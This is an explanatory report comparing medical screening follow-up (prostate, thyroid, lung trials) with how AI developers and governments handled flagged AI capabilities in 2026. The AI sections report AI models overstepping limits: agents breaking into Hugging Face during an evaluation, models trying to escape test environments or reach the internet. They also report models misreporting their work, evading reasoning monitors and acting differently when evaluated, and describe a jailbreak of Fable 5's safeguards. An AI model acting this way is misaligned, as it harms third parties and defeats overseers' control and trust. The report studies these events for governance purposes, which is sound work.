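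At ten years, about 99% of the men in every group had survived their prostate cancer. At 15 years about 97% had, and the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance. That doesn't prove monitoring is as safe as surgery, because the data are compatible with surgery cutting prostate cancer deaths by 69% or raising them by 39%. But the disease killed so few men in any group that even a large relative benefit would have saved few lives in 15 years.

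The side effects differed much more. *Patient-Reported Outcomes after Monitoring, Surgery, or Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* (Donovan, Hamdy and Lane, 2016) reports the men's answers to yearly questionnaires over six years, and *Patient-Reported Outcomes 12 Years after Localized Prostate Cancer Treatment* (Donovan, Hamdy and colleagues) extends the results to year 12. Before diagnosis, 1% of the men wore pads for leaking urine and 67% had erections firm enough for intercourse.

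| | Monitoring | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wore pads every day** | | | |
| 6 months | 4% | 46% | 5% |
| 6 years | 8% | 17% | 4% |
| 7 to 12 years | 9–11% | 18–24% | 3–8% |
| **Erections firm enough for intercourse** | | | |
| 6 months | 52% | 12% | 22% |
| 6 years | 30% | 17% | 27% |
| 12 years | 13–17% in all three groups | | |

All of these men had the same blood test and a biopsy, so the extra incontinence in the surgery group came from the decision to operate. Donovan and colleagues estimated that operating on five men instead of monitoring them left one more man incontinent two years later, and that operating on four left one more with erectile dysfunction. Radiotherapy caused little urinary incontinence, but by year 12 about 12% of the men in that group leaked stools at least once a week, compared with 6% in the other groups. But fewer men in the surgery group got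 up at least twice a night to urinate (34%, against 47% or 48% in the other groups), probably because an enlarged prostate no longer blocked the bladder.

The monitored men, who were living with untreated cancer, were no more anxious or depressed than the men in the other two groups, at least on general questionnaires. The trial can't show how much distress the diagnosis itself caused, because all the men had been diagnosed.

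Many men also did not stay with their assigned treatment. About 30% of the men assigned to monitoring had surgery or radiotherapy within three years, 55% within ten and 61% within 15, and 95 of the 553 men assigned to surgery started with monitoring instead. Comparing the assigned groups therefore understates the harm of having the operation. In the monitoring group at year 12, 3% of the men who had never had surgery or radiotherapy wore pads, compared with 16% of those who had. This comparison isn't randomised, and the men who switched may have differed from those who did not. By year 12, 59% of the group had switched, and these men accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the group's pad use.

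### What monitoring cost the men in ProtecT

Cancer spread twice as often among men assigned to monitoring as among men assigned to surgery, or in about 47 more men per 1,000. For every 1,000 men monitored, about nine more died of prostate cancer, a difference that chance could explain, and at least 130 fewer were wearing pads for incontinence in year 12. Many men would accept that trade-off, but a man who fears cancer more than incontinence could reasonably refuse it.

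Hamdy and colleagues had expected the extra spread to lead to extra deaths by 15 years, but it did not. Among men whose cancer had spread by year ten, three of the 22 in the monitored group had died of it by year 15, compared with seven of ten in the radiotherapy group. These numbers are small, and newer drugs probably kept some men alive. Some men lived 10 to 20 years after their cancer spread, so more deaths could still follow.

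The risk of monitoring rather than operating may also depend on age. Among men who were 65 or over at diagnosis, 12 of 205 in the monitoring group died of prostate cancer, compared with 6 of 200 in the surgery group. Among younger men, the figures were 5 of 340 and 6 of 353. Hamdy and colleagues advise caution about this result, which two similar trials did not find.

ProtecT's monitoring was less intensive than what doctors offer now. *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance*, a recent review, warns against applying the trial's figures directly to men with confirmed low-risk cancer, because the trial did not use MRI scans and relied mainly on PSA. More than a third of the men had intermediate or high-risk cancer by later criteria. Better selection should reduce the harm from waiting, though it takes more tests.

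The treatments have also changed, but this has reduced the harm less than one might hope. *Functional and quality of life outcomes of localised prostate cancer treatments* compares ProtecT with a later group of patients. Urinary leakage was more common after robotic surgery than after ProtecT's mostly open operations (10% versus 6%), while erectile dysfunction was less common (61% versus 71%).

The result also depends on how serious the cancers are. In a Scandinavian trial, surgery consistently helped men whose cancer had already caused symptoms, and half of these men had disease outside the prostate. ProtecT therefore supports a gentler response only to cancers that a blood test finds early.

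### An MRI scan between the blood test and the biopsy

Göteborg-2, a Swedish trial that began in 2015, changed who got a diagnosis, whereas ProtecT changed what happened after one. According to UroToday's *EAU 2024* (2024), 17,980 men took part, a little under half of those invited, and 7% of participants had a PSA of 3 nanograms per millilitre or more, the usual threshold for further tests.

In both groups, men above that threshold had an MRI scan of the prostate. The main difference was whether men with a clear scan then had a biopsy. In the first group, doctors took biopsies from every man, sampling the whole gland in a fixed pattern as well as any suspicious area on the scan. In the second, they took biopsies only from suspicious areas, so men with a clear scan usually had none. *Bi- or multiparametric MRI in a sequential screening program for prostate cancer* mentions one exception in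 the second group, for men with a PSA above 10, who also had the full set of samples.

*Results after Four Years of Screening for Prostate Cancer with PSA* (2024) reports the cancers found with each of the two approaches. "Insignificant" means the lowest grade of cancer, which seldom spreads, and "significant" means any higher grade.

| | Biopsy only after a suspicious scan | Biopsy for every man with a high PSA |
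|---|---|---|
| Men | 6,575 | 6,578 |
| Diagnosed with prostate cancer | 185 (2.8%) | 298 (4.5%) |
| Diagnosed with advanced or high-risk cancer | 15 | 23 |

Skipping the biopsy after a clear scan cut the risk of being diagnosed with an insignificant cancer by 57%. The risk fell by about half in the first round and by about three-quarters in later rounds, for which the men returned after two, four or eight years. The reduction is very unlikely to be due to chance.

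Skipping biopsies after a clear scan risks missing significant cancers. The men who had fewer biopsies had 16% fewer diagnoses of significant cancer, with a plausible range from 34% fewer to 7% more. Some of that gap may be cancers that the scans missed, or there may be no real gap. If doctors were missing many dangerous cancers, more of them should later turn up at an advanced stage. After four years, the men who had fewer biopsies had 15 advanced cancers, against 23 in the other group, but that difference could also be chance. Brett, a physician who summarized the trial for other doctors, notes that results on spread and death are at least several years away. The trial is convincing about overdiagnosis, but prostate cancer grows too slowly for four years of results to show whether having fewer biopsies is safe.

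Only five severe adverse events occurred among the 13,153 men, three in the group with more biopsies and two in the other. Most of the gain therefore came from fewer cancer diagnoses. About 17 fewer men in every 1,000 were diagnosed, which spared them the choice between the three options in ProtecT.

An extra step like this spares a larger share of people when few of them are ill. *Cost-effectiveness of Prostate Cancer Screening Using Magnetic Resonance Imaging or Standard Biopsy* reports that 75% of the men scanned in Göteborg-2 had a clear scan, compared with 30% in studies of men already under investigation for cancer.

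MRI gives false alarms too. The trial has a third group with a lower PSA threshold of 1.8. *4Kscore as a Pre-MRI Reflex Test for Men with PSA 1.80–2.99 ng/ml* describes 555 men whose PSA fell between that and the higher threshold. The scan looked suspicious in 116 of them. Biopsies found no cancer in 64 of the 116, an insignificant cancer in 25 and a significant one in 27. Doctors who lower the PSA threshold because they trust the scan could lose part of its benefit.

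### Watching small thyroid cancers in Japan

While South Korean surgeons were operating on nearly every thyroid cancer that screening found, Kuma Hospital in Kobe was observing many such cancers instead. The surgeon Akira Miyauchi had proposed in 1993 that the hospital offer observation for low-risk papillary cancers of up to one centimetre. *Early Diagnosis of Low-Risk Papillary Thyroid Cancer Results Rather in Overtreatment* gives his reasons. Autopsies often found thyroid cancers that nobody had known about, and screening had found the disease in 3.5% of otherwise healthy Japanese women. He inferred that most of these cancers never grow or grow very slowly, that surgeons could safely operate later on the few that did grow, and that operating on all of them would do more harm than good.

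Patients chose between immediate surgery and observation, which meant an ultrasound scan after six months and then once a year. *Clinical Trials of Active Surveillance of Papillary Microcarcinoma of the Thyroid* (Miyauchi, 2016) reports on 1,235 patients who chose observation. After ten years, 8% had a tumour that had grown by at least 3 millimetres, and 3.8% had new cancer in their lymph nodes. *Global research landscape and trends of papillary thyroid cancer therapy* cites another analysis that found tumour growth in 15.9% of patients over ten years. Surgeons operated on the patients whose cancer progressed. According to *A decade of thyroidology*, nobody had died of the disease or had distant spread, and observation cost about a quarter as much as immediate surgery.

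Because patients chose for themselves, those who had surgery may have had more worrying tumours or been more anxious. *Long-Term Outcomes of Active Surveillance and Immediate Surgery for Adult Patients* (Miyauchi, Ito and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to 5,646 patients, but it is also observational. Even without a fair comparison group, the absence of deaths is informative. If 3 in every 1,000 observed patients would have died, a group of 1,000 would have no deaths only about 5% of the time. Immediate surgery could therefore have saved very few of these patients within the period studied, and it would have exposed all of them to the risk of the nerve and calcium problems that Korean patients had.

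The main drawbacks here are repeated scans, possibly for decades, and a later operation for some. Both affect younger patients more. Miyauchi found that cancers were more likely to progress in people aged 40 or under, who also have the most years of scans ahead of them.

### A higher bar for lung nodules

Follow-up can also be made gentler by requiring a more worrying result before acting. In the National Lung Screening Trial, a scan was positive if it showed a nodule (a small spot on the lung) of 4 millimetres or more. *Performance of Lung-RADS in different target populations* explains that in 2014 the American College of Radiology published rules called Lung-RADS, which raised the threshold at a person's first scan to an average width of 6 millimetres.

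Researchers then applied the new rules to the old scans. The test was the same, down to the images, but this was a calculation and not a trial, because no doctor treated those patients under the new rules. *Reply to: Limitations of molecular testing*, a published letter on lung screening, reports that false positives at the first scan fell from 26.6% to 12.8% and sensitivity fell from 93.5% to 84.9%.

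Under the new rules, the share of cancers missed more than doubled, from 6.5% to 15.1%. If 10,000 people had a first scan and 100 of them had lung cancer, the new rules would spare about 1,370 people a false positive but miss about nine more cancers.

That trade-off looks less favourable once injuries are counted. So few false positives in the original trial led to a major complication that sparing 1,370 people a false positive would prevent fewer than one such complication. The main gain is fewer scans and less worry. *The pros and cons of lung cancer screening* cites a somewhat more favourable analysis, which suggests that the rules could prevent about a quarter of the invasive procedures that false positives cause. False positives would remain common, at 10% to 25% in three studies of the new rules.

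A cancer that the first scan does not flag may still be caught at the next yearly scan if the small nodule has grown. The harm from a year's delay depends on how fast the cancer grows, which nobody knows in advance. A still higher threshold would delay more diagnoses. In another analysis, raising it from 5 to 9 millimetres would cut false positives from 10.5% to 4.1%, but would delay diagnosis by more than nine months for about one lung cancer patient in ten.

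Doctors can reduce both errors by looking at growth as well as size. *Minimally invasive biomarkers for triaging lung nodules* puts the chance of cancer at about 1% for a nodule under 6 millimetres and 64% for one over 20. Between those extremes, a repeat scan can distinguish a stable scar from a tumour, which typically doubles in volume in 100 to 400 days. NELSON, a Dutch and Belgian screening trial, used this approach, and only 2.3% of the nodules at its first round were growing that fast. In one study, however, 16% of fast-growing nodules were benign. Repeat scans also expose people to more radiation and involve some months of waiting.

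### Why doctors were slow to wait

Active surveillance spread slowly even in the hospital that pioneered it for thyroid cancer. *Trends in the Implementation of Active Surveillance for Low-Risk Papillary Thyroid Microcarcinomas* describes how Kuma Hospital's president, Kanji Kuma, supported the idea and practiced it with his own patients, while some of his surgeons did not. Their objection was reasonable, because surgeons had traditionally removed every such cancer. There was no direct evidence that leaving one in place was safe, and that evidence could come only from patients who did not have immediate surgery.

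The hospital began publishing its results in 2003, and its use of surveillance rose gradually, though acceptance varied. Japanese guidelines adopted the approach in 2011, 18 years after the first patients began surveillance, and the American Thyroid Association followed in 2015. South Korean surgeons were still operating on nearly all their patients in those years, so the Kobe results evidently had little effect there.

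Evidence on prostate surveillance was similarly slow to arrive. The ProtecT trial started in 1999 and published its ten-year results in 2016. *Strategies adopted by men to deal with uncertainty and anxiety* reports that, in the meantime, trial staff had to tell monitored men that their cancer might progress unnoticed until it was too late to cure, and that there was little evidence on how best to monitor it. Programmes elsewhere differed on which men to include and when to start treatment.

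Some of the reluctance persisted after men had agreed to wait. Hamdy and colleagues report that many of those who left monitoring in the first years did so without any sign that the cancer was progressing, and suspect that the men or their doctors were anxious. The trial followed 98% of its participants for 15 years, so it shows what happens when men leave monitoring for treatment, but it provides little evidence about men who stop coming for blood tests. Men dropping out this way could be the larger danger in ordinary clinics, where nobody may notice a missed appointment. Reliable follow-up appointments matter more now that the American Cancer Society supports surveillance for low-risk prostate cancer than they did when most men had surgery.

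## What developers and governments do after an AI capability is flagged

A man with a high PSA usually decides what to do next with his doctor, under a guideline that neither of them wrote. When an evaluation suggests that an AI model is dangerous, its developer interprets the result and chooses the response under rules it wrote itself, called a safety framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the frameworks of 12 companies and note that new laws increasingly build on these frameworks.

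Between August and November 2026, the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic held back several models, but only some of these delays followed a capability flag.

### From a test result to a response

Testers might ask a model to find a flaw in a web browser and write code that exploits it. They compare the result with a threshold, which the company has usually described in words. People can disagree about whether a model would be a real help to someone trying to make a weapon, whereas a PSA of 4 is above a threshold of 3.

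Internal review comes next. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reads one report on what the model can do and another on how well the safeguards work. OpenAI says the group then judges how much risk remains and recommends whether to release the model. Executives can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decision.

If the model reaches a threshold, the company assigns it to a risk level, which determines how much protection it needs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such levels, High and Critical. Anthropic's equivalent is the AI Safety Level (ASL), and Google DeepMind's is the critical capability level. The table gives Anthropic's rules as of May 2025 and Google DeepMind's as of September 2025.

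| Company and level | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Reduce the risk of severe harm "sufficiently" before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Do the same during development too, even if it never plans to release the model |
| Anthropic, ASL-3 | Protect the model against theft by capable criminal groups, and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
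| Google DeepMind, critical capability level | Tighten security, and show in an internal review before general release that safeguards have made the risk acceptable |

The step from High to Critical at OpenAI matters most here because a Critical flag can interrupt the company's own research, whereas a High flag affects only the release. None of the three frameworks gives a number for acceptable risk.

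Security protects the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any restrictions. Safeguards limit what ordinary users can get from the model. OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests and adds classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. It also reviews activity afterwards to catch abuse that the refusals and classifiers missed.

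The company can then restrict access. Under an arrangement called trusted access, people whose identity and purpose the company has checked get fewer restrictions, so a bank's security team might be able to use abilities that other customers can't. If these measures aren't good enough, the company delays or cancels the release.

A developer may also have to notify the authorities. California requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, and developers who follow the European Union's code of practice send EU regulators a report on a model's risks by the time they release it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets both sets of rules. OpenAI says its separate Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and, unlike the legal rules, doesn't depend on the amount of computing power used in training. A flag under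 one framework therefore doesn't automatically create a duty under the other.

In a medical cascade, each step usually prompts a more invasive one. After an AI capability is flagged, the company can instead impose many restrictions at once and relax them as it learns more. The process is most like a medical cascade when the company runs further tests to find out whether the flag was right.

### The main flags so far

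| Date | Model | Flag | Precautionary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 safeguards, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | High, for biological and chemical weapons | Yes |
| February 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | High, for cyberattacks | Yes |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Possibly Critical, for cyberattacks | Yes |
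| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Critical, for cyberattacks | No |
| November 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | High, for AI self-improvement | No |

A precautionary flag is one a company raises because it can't rule out the danger. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons, but it could no longer clearly show that the model couldn't. OpenAI likewise said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent or GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the High level.

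In screening terms, the "cannot rule it out" standard is a very sensitive test with low specificity, so it should miss few dangerous models but flag some harmless ones. It also becomes easier to trigger as models improve, because testers cannot show that a model falls short of the threshold once it scores near the top of every available test.

It is also hard to learn afterwards whether a precautionary flag was correct. If a company restricts a model and nobody uses it to make a weapon, the safeguards may have prevented an attack, or the model may never have been capable of helping with one. Similarly, a man who has his prostate removed after screening may never learn whether he needed the surgery. Unlike his surgeon, the company can keep testing the model after restricting it, but it has to spend money and time on evaluations that might show the restrictions were unnecessary.

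OpenAI's claim about GPT-6.2 Astra is firmer. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi quotes the company's finding that the model meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement, which concerns the ability to speed up AI research. It is the first model at that level that OpenAI has released externally, and OpenAI also rates it Critical for cyberattacks.

### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the best documented case, and the only one in the table in which a company confirmed a precautionary flag on the same model. OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was at the High level for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, based on results from the first days of August and expert judgment. It announced this the next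 day.

A model is Critical for cyberattacks if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Before it had a final answer, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, such as isolated test environments and limited access to networks and tools. It extended automatic monitoring to all uses of Astra that involve taking actions, including training. It also said it would have government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own framework required it to slow development until the safeguards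 were ready. Axios' follow-up, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), suggests this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that many of the paused tasks were still waiting for secure environments eleven days later. Under the new monitoring, detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, they should pause the work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work.

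On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. A perfect score can mean that the model saw some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become known between June and August. Astra also did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and while taking it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led trials, it wrote an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a web page, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a well-protected operating system.

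This is strong evidence of a large jump in ability, but weaker evidence that the model met the exact threshold, because the published examples of new attacks cover a few systems and the first condition refers to "many". OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published. It also has mixed incentives. A Critical rating delays a product, but is also an advertisement of its strength to customers who want protection from hackers, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI considers sales of defensive cybersecurity a critical source of revenue.

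The safeguards improved along with the model. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in 12 still got past the model, and OpenAI relies on its classifiers and other checks to stop those.

On 3 September, OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanies a launch. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers got the full cyber abilities at first. OpenAI planned to give them to more defenders through a trusted access programme called Daybreak. Everyone else got a more cautious version, which OpenAI warned would sometimes block legitimate work, even work with no obvious link to cybersecurity.

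### Which delays came from the flag

Astra's story overlaps with an incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was running through a cyber evaluation called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. The break-in was a direct harm of the evaluation, like a bowel perforation during a colonoscopy. OpenAI's first response was therefore an attempt to make its testing and training safer, which would have been necessary even if no model had reached a new risk level.

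| What OpenAI held back | Main reason | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Hugging Face incident | A limited, safer version returned fairly quickly, and the rest case by case |
| Some training of its latest models, including Astra | Hugging Face incident | Two weeks |
| Its largest planned training run, for future versions of Astra | Higher safety standards after both events | Until 28 August |
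| Work on Astra that didn't meet the new security rules | Flag of 7 August | Much of it was still on hold on 18 August |
| Astra's release | Flag of 7 August | At most 27 days |

The last figure is an upper limit on the delay. OpenAI never published an original release date, but Astra launched 27 days after OpenAI announced the flag, and the flag can't have caused any delay before it existed. The delay was probably shorter, since OpenAI was unlikely to have planned the launch for the day it announced the flag.

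The reasons in the table come from OpenAI, whose accounts differ slightly. On 18 August it presented the two-week pause as part of its response to both events, but on 1 September it linked the pause to the Hugging Face incident alone. The later account is more plausible for the pause, because OpenAI had stopped some of this work immediately after that incident. The hold on the largest run is harder to attribute to one event. OpenAI kept that run on hold while it looked for more evidence that its models would behave as intended, a concern that the incident had raised and that Astra's new abilities made more serious.

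After the incident, OpenAI also began testing whether models would try to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving the hardest ExploitGym tasks. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but Zvi describes the model as highly aware of when it is being evaluated, sometimes without showing it, so it may have behaved better in these tests than it would elsewhere.

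A similar incident, again not a capability flag, led to another interruption in the autumn. On 20 September a research model in training used a flaw in the network settings to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company has since built a system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order.

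### GPT-6.1 Astra and the question of behaviour

Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was to be the next version. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

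A capability flag concerns what a model can do, whether a user asks for it or the model tries it on its own. GPT-6.1 Astra instead failed on whether it stays within what people have allowed. Restricting access to approved users addresses the first problem much better than the second, because a model can exceed its instructions even when its user is trustworthy. This helps explain why OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with limits, even though it was rated Critical, but withheld GPT-6.1 Astra altogether.

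The two problems are still connected, because an assistant that oversteps its instructions is more dangerous if it can break into other companies' computers than if it can only rearrange files. OpenAI might have tolerated the same lapses in a weaker model.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. According to the extracts from its safety report that Zvi quotes, it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of behaviour, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI didn't publish a threshold that GPT-6.1 Astra failed and GPT-6.2 Astra met, so outsiders can't easily check whether it applied the same standard to both.

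OpenAI has since made behaviour a more formal part of its process. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model needs one safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. The company also now trains its most advanced models without live internet access.

### Anthropic's delays in November

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced three delays in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The delays had different reasons, and some of the coverage confused them. For example, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) applies the six weeks to the release of a finished model, but they refer to a model that Anthropic had not yet begun to train.

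Anthropic moved the start of that training from November to January, or later if safety work is going too slowly. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that no safety or security incident prompted the decision, and that more than 100 additional employees are moving to safety projects in the meantime. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei as wanting "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety." The delay was not a response to a capability flag, because the model doesn't exist yet and so couldn't have been tested.

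The hold on general releases is much closer to one. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require. The company had evidently concluded that these models could do more damage if misused. But it did not announce that any of them had crossed a particular threshold, so this is at most an informal flag.

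The third delay affected Anthropic's own staff, whose use of one model the company limited while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes the training delay from the release pause, and IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* lists all three delays. IANS also notes that Anthropic had announced two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, so the hold did not stop every launch that autumn.

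Anthropic will also try a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to help build the next one. Like repeating a PSA test before a biopsy, the short delay gives people time to look again before a step that is hard to undo.

### What governments can do

None of the delays at OpenAI and Anthropic between August and November followed a public government order, and both companies presented them as their own decisions. Governments have some power to restrict a model, but how much varies widely between jurisdictions.

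| Government | Power over a model | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it | None |
| United States, federal | Can use export controls, but has no general power to block a model as too dangerous | Yes, in June 2026 |
| California | Can require safety frameworks and incident reports and seek fines, but can't block a release | No model blocked |

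The EU has the broadest power. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate the most capable general-purpose models itself. If it finds serious grounds for concern, it can ask the developer to reduce the risk or take the model off the European market, and a developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. These powers took effect only in August 2026, and the Commission has no record of using them against a flagged model. They apply mainly to models on the European market, so a model that a company uses only internally, like Astra in early August, is much harder for the Commission to regulate.

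The US government has no comparable law. It can restrict exports of sensitive technology, and it used export controls in June 2026 in the case of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In September, several companies also signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump on policing their own models. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Congress was negotiating at the start of December over bills to tighten export rules on AI chips. Those bills concern who can buy the hardware and would not let an official stop a company in California from releasing a model there.

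California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and follow them, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This gives some legal force to promises that were once voluntary. It also gives companies a reason to promise less, because they must follow what they publish.

Amodei wants Congress to go further. He proposes mandatory risk assessments, testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations, and evaluators inside the companies with the same kind of access as employees. Regulators could block a model's training, internal use or release if they found the risk unacceptable. He would also require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to build new ones. He still opposes a general halt to AI development, calling it infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian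 states might then get ahead.

The best argument for outside rules is that competition discourages companies from delaying a release. Mathur reports Amodei's view that six weeks is a substantial delay when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. Doctors paid for each procedure have a reason to do too much after a positive result, whereas AI companies earn money by releasing models, so they have a reason to do too little after a flag or to avoid raising one. Common rules would weaken that incentive, though a regulator blamed for disasters but not for useless delays might require too much.

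OpenAI's proposal, published on the same day as Amodei's essay, would tie limits to how well developers can monitor their models. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity is easy to compare between companies, but it is weak evidence of whether a model can attack a power grid. A limit based mainly on perplexity could hold back a model before anyone had shown that it could do anything dangerous, so OpenAI would combine that measure with other evaluations.

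## The suspension and blocked queries of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and all users lost access to it for about 18 days. Anthropic had also chosen to launch the model with a block on almost all questions about biology. These two cascades began with the same model, so they can be compared within a single case, as in a medical case report on one patient.

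On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. It gave Mythos 5 to a small number of approved organisations, which use it to find and repair flaws in important software under a programme called Project Glasswing. It released Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the underlying model as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The dispute that followed was about whether Fable 5's safeguards kept ordinary users from using that ability.

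### How the suspension happened

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested those safeguards and found a way around them. By wording requests in a certain way, they got Fable 5 to point out security flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the problem on a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies called senior officials.

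| Date | Event (US Eastern Time) |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon tells officials about the bypass |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's order reaches Anthropic |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline |
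| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 |

According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could have access to the models. US export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. It did not require Anthropic to switch the models off, but the company could not reliably check its users' nationality at short notice, so it cut off access for everyone.

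The legal basis was doubtful. Users of Fable 5 send questions over the internet and get answers, but they don't receive the model itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat that exchange as a release of technology. The Commerce Department also relied on a rule about military intelligence in specific countries, including Russia and China, but applied its order to foreigners from every country.

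### The government's reasons

The government's account has come out in pieces, mostly from unnamed officials. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Amodei had dismissed the bypass as a minor risk and refused to fix it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a description of the controls as "a last resort" after hours of pleading with the company. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access.

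Anthropic's side gives a different account of the day. According to Herrera and Nolan's source, the government had given no sign before the ultimatum that it considered Fable 5 a threat. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified officials of the launch several times and that they had not objected.

In *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, a Politico article, a White House official says that officials checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency (NSA) and felt they had "proof". At a hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, for this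 evaluation and did not claim that his own bureau had done it. He also said that other departments had not formally reviewed the order, because the rules did not require it.

The government may also have had other reasons. Semafor reports concern about Chinese access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched. By then, Anthropic had given Mythos to about 50 organisations beyond a list the administration had approved, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. The order covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5, which concern about Chinese access explains better than a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards does.

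The administration also had a political quarrel with Anthropic, and had already told federal agencies to stop using its models after a dispute over military contracts. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) cites an Axios report that officials disliked the outside expert Anthropic had asked to review Amazon's findings and considered her a "radical Democrat".

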